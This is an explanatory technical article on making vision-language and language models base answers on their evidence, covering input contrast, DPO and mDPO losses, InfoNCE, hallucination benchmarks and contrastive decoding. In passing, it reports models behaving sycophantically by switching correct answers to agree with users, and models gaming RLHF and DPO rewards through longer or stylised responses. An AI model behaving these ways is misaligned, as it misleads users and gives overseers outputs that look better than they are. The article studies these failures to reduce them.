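# Training models to rely on their evidence by contrasting true and altered inputs

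## What it means for an answer to rest on evidence

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text. When shown a photograph of a green banana and asked its colour, such a model may answer "yellow". That is correct for most bananas but wrong for this one, because the answer comes from what the model learned about bananas in training and not from the photograph. *VQA* (2015), an early paper on answering questions about images, already noted that "yellow" is a workable answer to "What color is the banana?" even without the image.

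The evidence is the part of the input that should decide the answer, such as a photograph, a passage from a document, or a reliable report from the user. The prior is what the model would answer from its training alone, without the evidence. Whether the answer should follow the evidence or the prior depends on the question. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) illustrates this with photographs of recoloured objects. Given a picture of a blue strawberry, the model should answer "blue" if asked what colour this strawberry is, and "red" if asked what colour strawberries usually are.

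A single answer rarely shows which source produced it. If the banana in a photograph is yellow, a model that uses the image and a model that ignores it give the same reply. Telling them apart requires an altered input, which is a copy of the true input with its evidence removed, corrupted, edited or swapped. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, ran such a test on a picture of a black banana. As they added more noise to the picture, the probability of "black" fell and the model began to favour "yellow" and "green", so the clean image had contributed to the answer. If the probabilities had not changed, the model would not have been using the image at all.

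One family of methods uses this test in training. These methods compare how likely a response is under the true input with how likely it is under an altered one, and they reward the difference. Rewarding dependence on the input may not make answers more faithful to it, because a model can change its answer whenever the input changes and still be wrong every time.

### Three failures that overlap

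Answering "yellow" for the green banana is context-ignoring: the model answers from its prior although the input supplies evidence that should decide the matter.

Hallucination means stating something that the input does not support. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a parked motorcycle with nobody on it. When asked for the rider's gender, the open model LLaVA replied that the rider was a woman. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also counts it as hallucination when a model mentions an object whose presence cannot be confirmed or ruled out from the image.

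Sycophancy is changing or shading an answer to agree with the user when no evidence calls for it. Suppose the model correctly says "green", the user replies "I'm fairly sure it's yellow", and the model switches even though nothing about the photograph has changed. If the user had instead reliably reported that the camera gives everything a green tint, revising the answer would be reasonable. A related problem is accepting a false premise in a question. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) show in *MDPO* that a small vision-language model often accepted a false description of the image because the question contained it.

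Context-ignoring concerns where an answer came from and hallucination concerns what it contains, so a reply can show either or both. A model that answers "yellow" for a yellow banana without using the image is ignoring context, though its answer is right. A model that misreads a blurry scooter as a bicycle has used the image but hallucinated. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) tried to separate these causes in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* by checking each invented object against two other models, one that predicted objects from the image alone and a language model that predicted words from the preceding words alone. In a caption about "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork", the language model predicted the fork, which was not in the image. Captioning systems that hallucinated more tended to make this kind of error.

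Sycophancy fits the scheme least well. A sycophantic model depends heavily on its input, but on the wrong part of it, so rewarding dependence in general could make the sycophancy worse.

Models still sometimes answer from their priors instead of the evidence, though this has become much rarer in the best models. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) tested models on images that contradict expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder instead of a parrot. They counted an image only if the model gave the expected answer without seeing it, which showed that the model had a prior to overcome. With the picture, eleven open models answered according to the image in 64 to 82% of cases. The figure was 90% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, 92% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 95% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, excluding the roughly one-tenth of replies that matched neither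 answer.

Poor perception is only part of the explanation. Blurring the image shifts answers towards the prior, as does a stronger prior, but in the open models these two factors together explained only 3 to 10% of the variation between cases. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) examined cases in which a model answered probing questions about the visual evidence correctly and then completed a caption wrongly. Making the caption's wording less leading could change the completion without changing the answers to the probes. Vankadaru and DuTell likewise found that sharpening or enlarging the crucial object in a clear image did not help, and concluded that a correction probably has to act inside the model. This supports training, but does not yet favour any particular kind. Vankadaru and DuTell also cite work on text-only models, which often answer from memory when a document contradicts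 what they have learned.

### Why ordinary training permits this

The early question-answering models learned by minimizing cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. This loss does not depend on how the model arrived at that probability. If a picture shows a yellow banana and the model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22, whether the model took the colour from the picture or from the word "banana" in the question.

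Training does push the model to use the image when a banana is an unusual colour, but such bananas are rare. Suppose 95 in every 100 are yellow and the rest green. A model that ignores the image and always assigns 0.95 to "yellow" and 0.05 to "green" has an average loss of about 0.20, so using the image perfectly could reduce its loss by no more than that. *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) gave this explanation and reported that a model given only the questions, with no images, answered about 44% of a standard test set correctly. On a version whose test answers follow a different distribution from the training answers, a question-only model answered 16% correctly. *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (Agrawal, Batra and Parikh, 2016) called the systems of that time "stubborn" because they kept the same answer across different images.

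Longer responses bring a further problem, since most automatic scores reward resemblance to human-written text. Rohrbach and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a woman on a mobile phone. A caption that added a nonexistent bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a common measure of similarity to reference captions, while a correct caption without the bench scored 0.54. Training directly on CIDEr often led models to invent objects more often. For one captioning model, it raised CIDEr from 107.6 to 117.2 (here multiplied by 100) and the share of captions with an invented object from 8.4% to 13.6%.

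Training on human judgements does not automatically make a model's answers rest on evidence. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then trains the language model to score well with it. When Sun and colleagues applied ordinary RLHF to a vision-language model, its rating on a general helpfulness test rose from 86.3 to 93.4, but its score on their hallucination test stayed at 1.8 out of 6. The model had learned to earn higher rewards by writing longer answers. Giving the reward model captions of the image, so that it could check the claims, raised the hallucination score modestly, to 2.1. They also blame imitation, because the people who write the example answers do not know what the model can make out in a picture, so copying those answers teaches it to guess.

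### The probability of a response, and learning from preferences

To reward dependence on the input, one first needs a number for how strongly a model favours a response. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response $y$ to an input $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

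$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model and $y_{<i}$ is the tokens before the $i$-th. Every token counts equally in this sum, although few depend on the evidence. In "The banana is yellow", only the last word depends much on the photograph; the others would be nearly as likely with a blank picture. A response can therefore be probable mainly because it is well phrased. *RLHF-V* (2023), which trains on human corrections of hallucinated passages, addresses this by giving the corrected passages five times the weight of the rest.

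Many of the training methods that use altered inputs build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for RLHF. DPO needs no separate reward model. It trains on preference pairs, each with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ to the same input $x$, such as "The banana is green" and "The banana is yellow".

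The derivation starts from a standard model of choice, in which the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. RLHF looks for a model that earns a high reward without straying far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the starting model, and a constant $\beta$ sets the price of straying. Let $\rho(x, y) = \pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the ratio of a response's probability under the model to its probability under the reference model. For the best possible model under those terms, this ratio has a known form:

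$$\rho(x, y) = \frac{e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best model thus takes the reference model's probabilities and scales them up or down according to reward. The term $Z(x)$, the partition function, makes the results add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is impractical. But the formula also works in reverse and gives the reward that a model implies:

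$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \rho(x, y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

A response thus has a high implicit reward if training has made it much more likely than it was under the reference model. $Z(x)$ depends on the input and not on the response. When both responses answer the same input, the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is identical for each and disappears on subtraction. (It need not disappear when the inputs differ, an objection that Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, raise against some methods that compare images.) What remains is the DPO loss, averaged over the preference pairs:

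$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(x, y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

The subscript $\theta$ means that the ratio is for the model being trained. For example, suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that the reference model gives the "green" response a probability of 0.3 and the "yellow" one 0.6. Before training, the two models agree, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.693. If training swaps the two probabilities, the loss falls to about 0.626. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and the updates are largest for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

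Both sides of this comparison use the same photograph. No term in the loss measures how the model's preference for "green" would change with a different picture, so a model can lower the loss by favouring "green" for this question whatever the picture shows. In practice, Wang and colleagues found that DPO did about as well on a hallucination test after they deleted every image from the training data. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that models also exploit the length and style of responses under DPO, as they do under RLHF.

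### How researchers measure hallucination

Sun and colleagues built MMHalBench, one of four benchmarks that recur in this literature. It has 96 open-ended questions about images. GPT-4 grades each answer for quality and hallucination by comparing it with a human-written answer and a list of the objects in the image.

Object HalBench measures how well the objects a model mentions in detailed image descriptions match human annotations. It reports the two CHAIR rates that Rohrbach and colleagues devised. CHAIR$_i$ is the share of object mentions that are hallucinated, and CHAIR$_s$ is the share of sentences (in later work, of whole responses) with at least one hallucinated object. If a description mentions four objects and one is not in the image, its CHAIR$_i$ is 25%.

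*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests both free descriptions and answers about the existence, attributes and relations of objects, without using a language model as judge. According to *Attention Reallocation* (2025), it scores descriptions by their CHAIR rate, by how many of the annotated objects the model mentions, and by how closely the objects it invents resemble those a person might invent.

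POPE asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, and the right answer to half of them is no. Leng and colleagues note that in its hardest setting, the absent objects are ones that often appear alongside those present, which is where relying on a prior is most misleading.

These scores need careful interpretation. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges in 94% of cases on MMHalBench when rating answers from two models. *RLHF-V* found GPT-4 unreliable on the same benchmark because the annotations GPT-4 relies on are incomplete, and used human raters to measure the hallucination rate instead. Short or evasive answers can also score well on MMHalBench, as its makers acknowledge. A model that names fewer objects has fewer chances to invent one, so a fall in AMBER's hallucination rate is better evidence of improvement when coverage holds steady.

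## How the contrast between two inputs becomes a score and a loss

DPO fixes the input and compares two responses. To train a model to use its evidence, one can instead fix the response $y$ and compare two inputs, the true input $x$ and an altered input $x'$. The difference between the two log-probabilities is the input contrast:

$$C(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x')$$

A positive contrast means the response is more likely with the evidence intact. Suppose a model has written "The banana is" and gives "green" as the next word a probability of 0.9 when it has the photograph of the green banana and 0.05 when it has a blank picture. That word adds ln(0.9/0.05), or about 2.89, to the contrast, while the three words before it add almost nothing. The subtraction therefore removes most of the effect of good phrasing on the response's probability. But the contrast is still a sum over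 tokens, so a long response has more tokens that can raise it than a short one.

Averaging the contrast over the responses a model generates from the true input gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its response distributions for the true and altered inputs. Some reinforcement learning methods reward this divergence directly.

### When the contrast measures information

Information theory has a similar score. Split the input into the evidence $e$ and the question $q$. The pointwise mutual information between the evidence and a response is

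$$\text{pmi}(e; y \mid q) = \log \frac{p(y \mid e, q)}{p(y \mid q)}$$

The denominator is the probability of the response given the question alone, which is the average of $p(y \mid e', q)$ over all the evidence $e'$ that might have come with that question. The input contrast therefore equals the pointwise mutual information when the altered input gives the response this average probability. Averaging the pointwise score over many cases gives the mutual information, which measures how informative the evidence is about the response. *InfoMem* (2026) trains models to keep a running memory while they read long documents. It starts from mutual information as the ideal reward, but because that is hard to estimate, it instead scores each case by how much the final memory raises the model's support for the correct answer.

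The model's probability for an answer given a single swapped photograph rarely equals its average probability for that answer. In the earlier collection, 95 of every 100 bananas are yellow and the rest are green. If a model assigns "green" a probability of 0.98 for a green banana and 0.01 for a yellow one, its average probability of "green" is 0.0585, so the pointwise mutual information for a green banana is ln(0.98/0.0585), or about 2.82. The contrast is 4.58 if the swapped photograph shows a yellow banana and 0 if it shows another green one. Even the average contrast over random swaps, 4.36, is too high, because it subtracts the average of the logarithms, which is never larger than the logarithm of the average.

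A blank picture raises a different problem: a model that never saw one in training may respond oddly, for instance by remarking that the picture is blank, and its probabilities are then a poor measure of what it would expect without the evidence. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) addresses this by fine-tuning two models, one on the normal inputs and one on empty inputs with the same labels. The score is the log-probability of the correct label under the first model minus its log-probability under the second. Most training methods that use altered inputs run one network on both inputs instead, which takes less compute but weakens the link to mutual information.

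The score also depends on what the model can extract from the evidence. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example of encryption, which leaves the mutual information between a text and its label unchanged because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt the text. But a model that cannot decrypt the text cannot use it to predict the label. Similarly, a low input contrast may mean that the photograph is irrelevant to the answer, or that it is relevant but the model cannot read it.

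### One true input among many swapped ones

A better approximation to the average comes from using many swapped inputs and averaging their probabilities before taking the logarithm. Let $x_1$ be the true input and $x_2, \dots, x_K$ be inputs with evidence from other examples. The InfoNCE loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x_1)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \pi(y \mid x_j)}$$

This loss is the cross-entropy for predicting which of the $K$ inputs a given response answers. It is low when the response is much more likely under its own input than under the others. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced it with a learned scoring function in place of $\pi$. A language model doesn't need that function because it already computes the probabilities. With only one swapped input, the loss reduces to $-\log \sigma(C(y))$, the logistic loss of the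 input contrast.

Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, proved that $\log K$ minus the average loss never exceeds the mutual information if the responses come from the model and the swapped inputs are random draws. Leaving the true input out of the denominator gives a corresponding average that is never less than the mutual information. With a single swapped input, this upper bound is the average input contrast, which is why the figure in the banana example was too high.

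The lower bound cannot exceed $\log K$, however informative the evidence is. With one true and one swapped input, this limit is one bit. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, show that the bound can be too low even when the true mutual information is within this limit. When the true value is 2 bits, the bound can reach at most about 1.19 bits with four inputs and 1.93 with 64. They conclude that InfoNCE is not a valid estimate of mutual information. They also found that a corrected version, which gave much better estimates, did not improve the performance of image models trained with it. A method's success with a contrastive loss is therefore not evidence that it measures information accurately.

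Ryu and colleagues also note that the loss depends only on ratios, a property that matters more for training. If a response becomes half as likely under every input, the numerator and denominator both halve and the loss stays the same.

*Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) applies InfoNCE to a language model. Its method, SAMI, varies a "constitution", a short list of principles that the model should follow. One language model writes the principles and their opposites. For each query, the model being trained answers under two different constitutions, and SAMI computes the log-probability of each answer under each constitution. Training raises the probability of each answer under its own constitution relative to its probability under the other. A second term compares the two answers under the same constitution, which makes the objective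 more stable. SAMI needs no human preference labels.

The final version of the small Mistral-7B model had received only six updates, on 768 examples. GPT-4 judged that its answers followed the constitution better than the original model's in 66% of cases for helpfulness queries and 77% for harmlessness queries. A follow-up, *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (2024), compared SAMI with DPO on a different model, using answers that a stronger model had written. GPT-4 judged that the SAMI model followed the principles better 57.5% of the time.

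These results show that contrasting inputs can make a model depend more on a chosen part of its prompt. They do not concern truthfulness, because a constitution is an instruction, not evidence. Fränken and colleagues also report that long training without some restraint can lead the model to produce "gibberish", which they limited by keeping the number of updates small. The method also favours longer answers, and in summarization they limited this effect by including a principle that answers should be concise.

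### From DPO to the conditional preference loss

mDPO, the method of Wang and colleagues, reaches a similar loss from preference learning. It keeps DPO's model of choice but takes one good response $y_w$ and models the probability that this response suits the true input better than the altered one:

$$p(x \succ x' \mid y_w) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x', y_w)\big)$$

Substituting DPO's formula for the implicit reward, $\beta \log \rho + \beta \log Z$, for both rewards gives the following difference inside the logistic function:

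$$\beta \log \rho_\theta(x, y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x', y_w) + \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log Z(x')$$

mDPO drops the last two terms. What remains is the conditional preference loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(x, y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x', y_w)\big)$$

Each $\rho$ contains one probability from the model in training and one from the reference model. Grouping the terms by model instead of by input shows the connection to the input contrast:

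$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,C_\theta(y_w) - C_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\,]\big)$$

The loss rewards an increase in the input contrast over the reference model's, rather than a large contrast in itself. Every pair starts with a loss of ln 2, however much the response already depended on the evidence.

The full mDPO loss is the sum of this term, an anchor term, and the ordinary DPO loss, which still teaches the model which of two responses is better. Wang and colleagues developed it for images, but they point out that it could help wherever an input has several parts and training might lead a model to neglect one of them. The derivation doesn't require $x$ and $x'$ to differ in an image, so they could differ in a retrieved document or a user's report.

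The loss also extends to several altered inputs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, ask for the true image to rank above all $N$ altered ones. Writing $s(x) = \beta \log \rho_\theta(x, y_w)$, their loss for one example amounts to

$$-\log \frac{e^{s(x)}}{e^{s(x)} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s(x'_i)}}$$

This loss has the form of InfoNCE, with the probabilities measured relative to the reference model. The two losses would be identical if $\beta$ were 1 and the reference model gave the response the same probability under every image. Li and colleagues also showed that each altered image's weight in the training signal is proportional to $e^{s(x'_i)}$, so most of the correction comes from the images under which the response's probability is highest relative to its probability under the reference model.

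### Two models with the same loss

The conditional preference loss depends only on a difference, so very different models can score equally well on it. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model gives the right answer a log-probability of −1.0 under the true input and −1.2 under the altered one. The table compares the reference model with two models that training might produce.

| | Reference model | Model A | Model B |
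|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, true input | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| Log-probability, altered input | −1.2 | −2.2 | −3.0 |
| Input contrast | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Margin, β × (contrast − 0.2) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Conditional preference loss | 0.693 | 0.635 | 0.635 |
| Anchor loss | 0.693 | 0.683 | 0.724 |
| Sum of the two losses | 1.386 | 1.318 | 1.359 |

The two trained models have the same contrast, margin and conditional preference loss. But under the true input, model A gives the right answer a probability of 45%, up from the reference model's 37%, while model B gives it only 20%. Training has made model B more dependent on the evidence but less likely to answer correctly. The only difference between the two models is that model B's probability for the answer is lower by the same factor under both inputs, which doesn't change the InfoNCE loss either.

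Training can move towards model B even though each update is meant to raise the first log-probability and lower the second. Both come from the same weights, and the two inputs may have much in common, so a change to the weights that makes the answer less likely under the altered input can also make it less likely under the true one. The logarithm makes this worse. Raising a probability from 0.37 to 0.47 adds 0.24 to its logarithm, but lowering one from 0.30 to 0.20 subtracts 0.41. The log-probability under the true input also cannot rise above 0, which limits the gain in this example to 1.0, while the one under the altered input can fall without limit. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) similarly argues that in ordinary DPO, pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero lowers the loss whatever happens to the preferred response.

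In experiments, ordinary DPO has lowered the probability of the preferred response. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports training three small language models on a single prompt with two one-word answers, such as "Yes" and "No". In every run, the probability of the preferred word fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. When the two words were close in meaning, the probability often moved to words with the opposite meaning. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that DPO generally tends to drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero, and cites about a dozen papers that found this. Wang and colleagues found that the preferred response became less likely when they applied DPO to vision-language models.

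Their remedy is the anchor term, which involves only the preferred response and the true input:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(x, y_w) - \delta\big)$$

The constant $\delta$ is the level that the implicit reward should exceed. The default in mDPO is 0, so the anchor term falls below ln 2 only if the response is more likely than under the reference model. The term is $-\log \sigma(0.02)$, or 0.683, for model A and $-\log \sigma(-0.06)$, or 0.724, for model B, although the two models have the same conditional preference loss.

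The anchor only penalizes a negative reward for the preferred response, although Wang and colleagues describe it as forcing that reward to be positive. In the table, the two losses for model B add up to 1.359, which is still less than the reference model's 1.386. If training could reach model B but not model A, it would therefore lower the total by moving to model B. Doubling the anchor's weight would barely reverse the order, giving 2.082 for model B and 2.079 for the reference model. mDPO weights its three losses equally, whereas Liu and colleagues use a similar anchor with an adjustable weight.

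### The terms that do not cancel

The two terms that mDPO drops cancel in ordinary DPO, where the inputs are the same, but here $Z(x)$ generally differs from $Z(x')$. Liu and colleagues argue that without these terms, the loss no longer follows from the theory behind DPO. If $u$ is mDPO's margin and $c = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log Z(x')$ is the missing offset, the full derivation gives a loss of $-\log \sigma(u + c)$, whereas mDPO uses $-\log \sigma(u)$.

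The objection is correct as algebra, but Liu and colleagues' own calculation limits its force. $Z$ depends on the reference model and on the reward that people's preferences are supposed to reflect, neither of which changes as the weights $\theta$ change. The gradients of the two losses are therefore

$$-\sigma\big(-(u + c)\big)\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial \theta} \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\sigma(-u)\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial \theta}$$

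For any one pair, both gradients point in the same direction, and the offset changes only the pair's weight. With $u = 0.12$, as for models A and B, mDPO gives the pair a weight of 0.47. An offset of 1 would lower the weight to 0.25, and an offset of −1 would raise it to 0.71.

Differences of that size could matter because an update adds up the gradients of many pairs, so changing their weights can change the direction of the total. The offset would also alter the balance between the conditional preference loss and the other two terms of mDPO. Liu and colleagues interpret the offset as the difference in the overall quality of the reference model's responses to the two inputs. They argue that without it, a model may focus too much on uninformative images and too little on complex ones. The offset is bounded, though, because $\beta \log Z(x)$ always lies between the lowest and highest rewards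 that any response to $x$ can receive. If all rewards lay between 0 and 1, the offset would lie between −1 and 1.

mDPO can also be read as having no missing terms. Rafailov and colleagues show that preferences between responses to the same input determine the reward only up to an amount that depends on the input. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every response to one photograph would not change which of them people prefer. Among all the rewards that fit the preferences equally well, DPO's formula gives the one for which $Z(x) = 1$ for every input, and with that reward the offset is zero. Using the conditional preference loss then means assuming that this reward also governs comparisons between inputs. This assumption is substantive, since data about preferences between responses cannot show whether it is true. But it is not unreasonable, because it means judging a response against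 other responses the model might give to the same input rather than on a scale shared by all inputs.

In the derivation from a fixed reward, the partition term $Z$ does not change during training, and it is always 1 when computed from the model's own implicit reward. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) instead describes it as dependent on the model in training. If that were so, the offset would contribute its own gradient, and the conclusion about direction would not hold.

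In the same paper's experiments, a version of DPO that compared images scored 1.97 points lower than a version without the mismatch when trained on synthetic data, and 0.56 points lower on edited images. Both differences are modest. The partition function may not be the cause, because removing the mismatch also changes what the model is trained to do: it compares responses to the same image instead of comparing images. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem with a loss that compares two responses under each of two images, so $Z$ cancels for each image separately.

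### A high contrast does not make a statement true

The input contrast measures whether a response depends on the input, and a false statement can depend on it strongly. The model that misreads a blurry scooter as a bicycle might give "There is a bicycle" a log-probability of −0.5 with the photograph and −5.0 with a blank picture. This contrast of 4.5 is higher than most true statements about the photograph would get, and rewarding it would reinforce the mistake. The choice of altered input can also inflate the score. If the altered picture is pure noise and the model describes the noise, almost any sentence about streets and vehicles will have a high contrast, including sentences about vehicles that are not there.

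In a preference loss, any assurance of truth comes from choosing a good response as $y_w$, not from the contrast. Similarly, Ethayarajh and colleagues' score depends on knowing the correct label, because they compute the score for that label. On three language tasks, it averaged between 2.45 and 3.03 bits higher for examples that the model classified correctly than for those it got wrong. A low score is therefore a useful warning that the model may be wrong. For example, "Wash you!", which the dataset marks as ungrammatical, scored −4.6 bits, which means the model considered the correct label about 24 times less likely after seeing the sentence than without any input. A model can still be right when the score is negative, as long as it gives the correct label most of the probability.

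A true statement may also produce almost no contrast, because the model would have expected it anyway. *LongR* (2026) rewards models for quoting passages that the context makes much easier to predict. In one of its examples, a passage containing a random identifier scored 0.91, which was deserved because the question called for that identifier. A common-sense sentence that agreed with the context scored only 0.38, because it was predictable without the context. The reward also depends on the question. When two passages both contained random identifiers, the one relevant to the question scored higher, and when the question changed, the ranking changed to match.

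Training a model to increase the contrast can do harm when the true answer is predictable without the evidence. Suppose a model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.97 when shown a photograph of a yellow banana and 0.95 when shown a blank picture. The contrast is about 0.02. Raising the first probability to 1 would increase the contrast only to 0.05. Any larger contrast requires lowering the probability of "yellow" for the blank picture, which weakens the model's correct prediction that bananas are yellow.

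## Using the contrast while generating text

Contrastive decoding can use the input contrast to change a model's answers without any training. While the model writes, the method computes the contrast for every candidate token and adds it to the token's ordinary score. Because the weights stay the same, the results show fairly directly whether the contrast carries useful information.

### How contrastive decoding chooses a token

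Before a language model picks a token, it gives each candidate a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Contrastive decoding needs two sets of logits for each new token:

1. Run the model on the true input $x$ and the text written so far.
2. Run the same model on the altered input $x'$ and the same text.
3. Combine the two logits of each candidate token $w$.
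4. Discard the candidates that are improbable under the true input.
5. Choose a token from the rest, add it to the text in both runs, and start again.

The combined score in step 3 is

$$z_{\text{cd}}(w) = (1+\alpha)\,z(w \mid x) - \alpha\,z(w \mid x') = z(w \mid x) + \alpha\,\big[z(w \mid x) - z(w \mid x')\big]$$

The expression in square brackets equals the token's input contrast plus a constant, which is the same for every token and so doesn't affect the final probabilities. The strength $\alpha$ is often 1, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary decoding.

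Step 4 is the plausibility constraint. It keeps a token only if

$$\pi(w \mid x) \geq \beta \max_{w'} \pi(w' \mid x)$$

With the common value $\beta = 0.1$, a token must be at least a tenth as probable as the most probable one.

Suppose a model is describing a photograph of the green banana and has written "The banana is". The altered input is the same photograph with heavy noise added. For simplicity, suppose only three words can come next.

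| | yellow | green | blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, true input | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Probability, altered input | 0.90 | 0.0998 | 0.0002 |
| Input contrast | −0.49 | 1.44 | 5.01 |
| Combined score, α = 1 | −1.09 | 0.57 | 1.50 |
| Final probability without the constraint | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Final probability with the constraint | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0 |

Without the contrast, greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, would choose "yellow". The contrast lowers the score of "yellow", because the noised photograph makes that token even more likely, and raises the score of "green". But it raises "blue" the most, because the small probability of "blue" is divided by a much smaller one. The constraint removes "blue" because its probability of 0.03 is below the threshold of 0.055.

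The correction works here because "green" has a larger contrast than "yellow". Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *CONCOR* that contrastive decoding favours the correct token over a wrong one only when the correct token has the larger contrast. If the noised photograph kept its green tint and the model gave "green" a probability of 0.6 and "yellow" 0.3, the contrasts would be −0.36 and 0.61, and the method would strengthen the mistake.

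### Which part of the input to alter

Contrastive decoding began with text-only models. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) recount in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* that a weak "amateur" model ran alongside the main one, and the method lowered the scores of tokens that only the amateur favoured. Later methods use the same model in both roles and weaken the amateur's input instead.

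The simplest way to alter a document is to leave it out. Shi, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, call the resulting method context-aware decoding. In their example, a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but the language model LLaMA still answers that Argentina has won two. The model also favours "Two" without the document, so subtracting those scores makes "Two" less likely. The method adds the model's estimate of the pointwise mutual information between the document and the next token. If the document doesn't change the probabilities, the contrast has no effect, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Zhao, Monti and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding*, use irrelevant passages for the contrast.

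For images, the visual contrastive decoding (VCD) of Leng and colleagues subtracts the scores the model gives under a noised picture. In their test with the black banana, noise had pushed the model towards its prior. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) leaves the picture unchanged and puts a misleading role description before the prompt. Self-introspective decoding (SID) uses the attention weights in the model's early layers to rank the pieces of the image, and keeps only the least informative ones for the second run, without adding noise or changing the prompt. The second run therefore has a shorter input and takes less compute.

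### The early gains

Shi and colleagues reported that context-aware decoding raised LLaMA-30B's score on the NQ-Swap test from 9.6% to 37.7%. In this test, the answer in a document is replaced with a random name, and a reply is correct if it gives the replacement. On a test that asks for a familiar proverb with an unfamiliar ending, the model's score rose from 25.8% to 50.6%. Summaries by all eight models they tried also became more consistent with their source articles, according to automatic measures.

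The gains were much smaller for FLAN-T5, a model already trained to follow instructions. Its larger version's score rose from 73.0% to 77.1% on NQ-Swap but fell from 85.5% to 82.5% when the documents were unaltered. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall to FLAN-T5's training data, which included those questions.

VCD became well known for its results on POPE, the benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects. In *ClearSight*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) state that VCD's gain on POPE is 4%, but in their own comparison, which used greedy decoding throughout, they found gains of only 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points across three models and three sets of questions.

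### Why POPE scores rose

In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) attribute the POPE gains to a shift towards answering "Yes" and to the plausibility constraint.

With greedy decoding, the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to only 39.2% of one set of questions, although "Yes" was correct for half of them. VCD raised that share to 46.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set, the model already answered "Yes" too often, in 54.0% of cases. VCD raised that share to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

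LLaVA's answers to the altered images explain this pattern. Given only the noised images, it answered "Yes" to 28.2% of the questions in the first set. The noise hid the objects, and the model tended to answer that they were absent instead of inventing others. Subtracting scores that favour "No" then pushes answers towards "Yes", whether or not the object is in the picture.

Yin and colleagues compared VCD with two tricks that don't improve the model's perception of the image. Answering "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" were close scored 89.6% on the first set, a point above VCD. A larger LLaVA model scored 90.2% when the prompt also asked it to answer "Yes" if possible, again a point above VCD.

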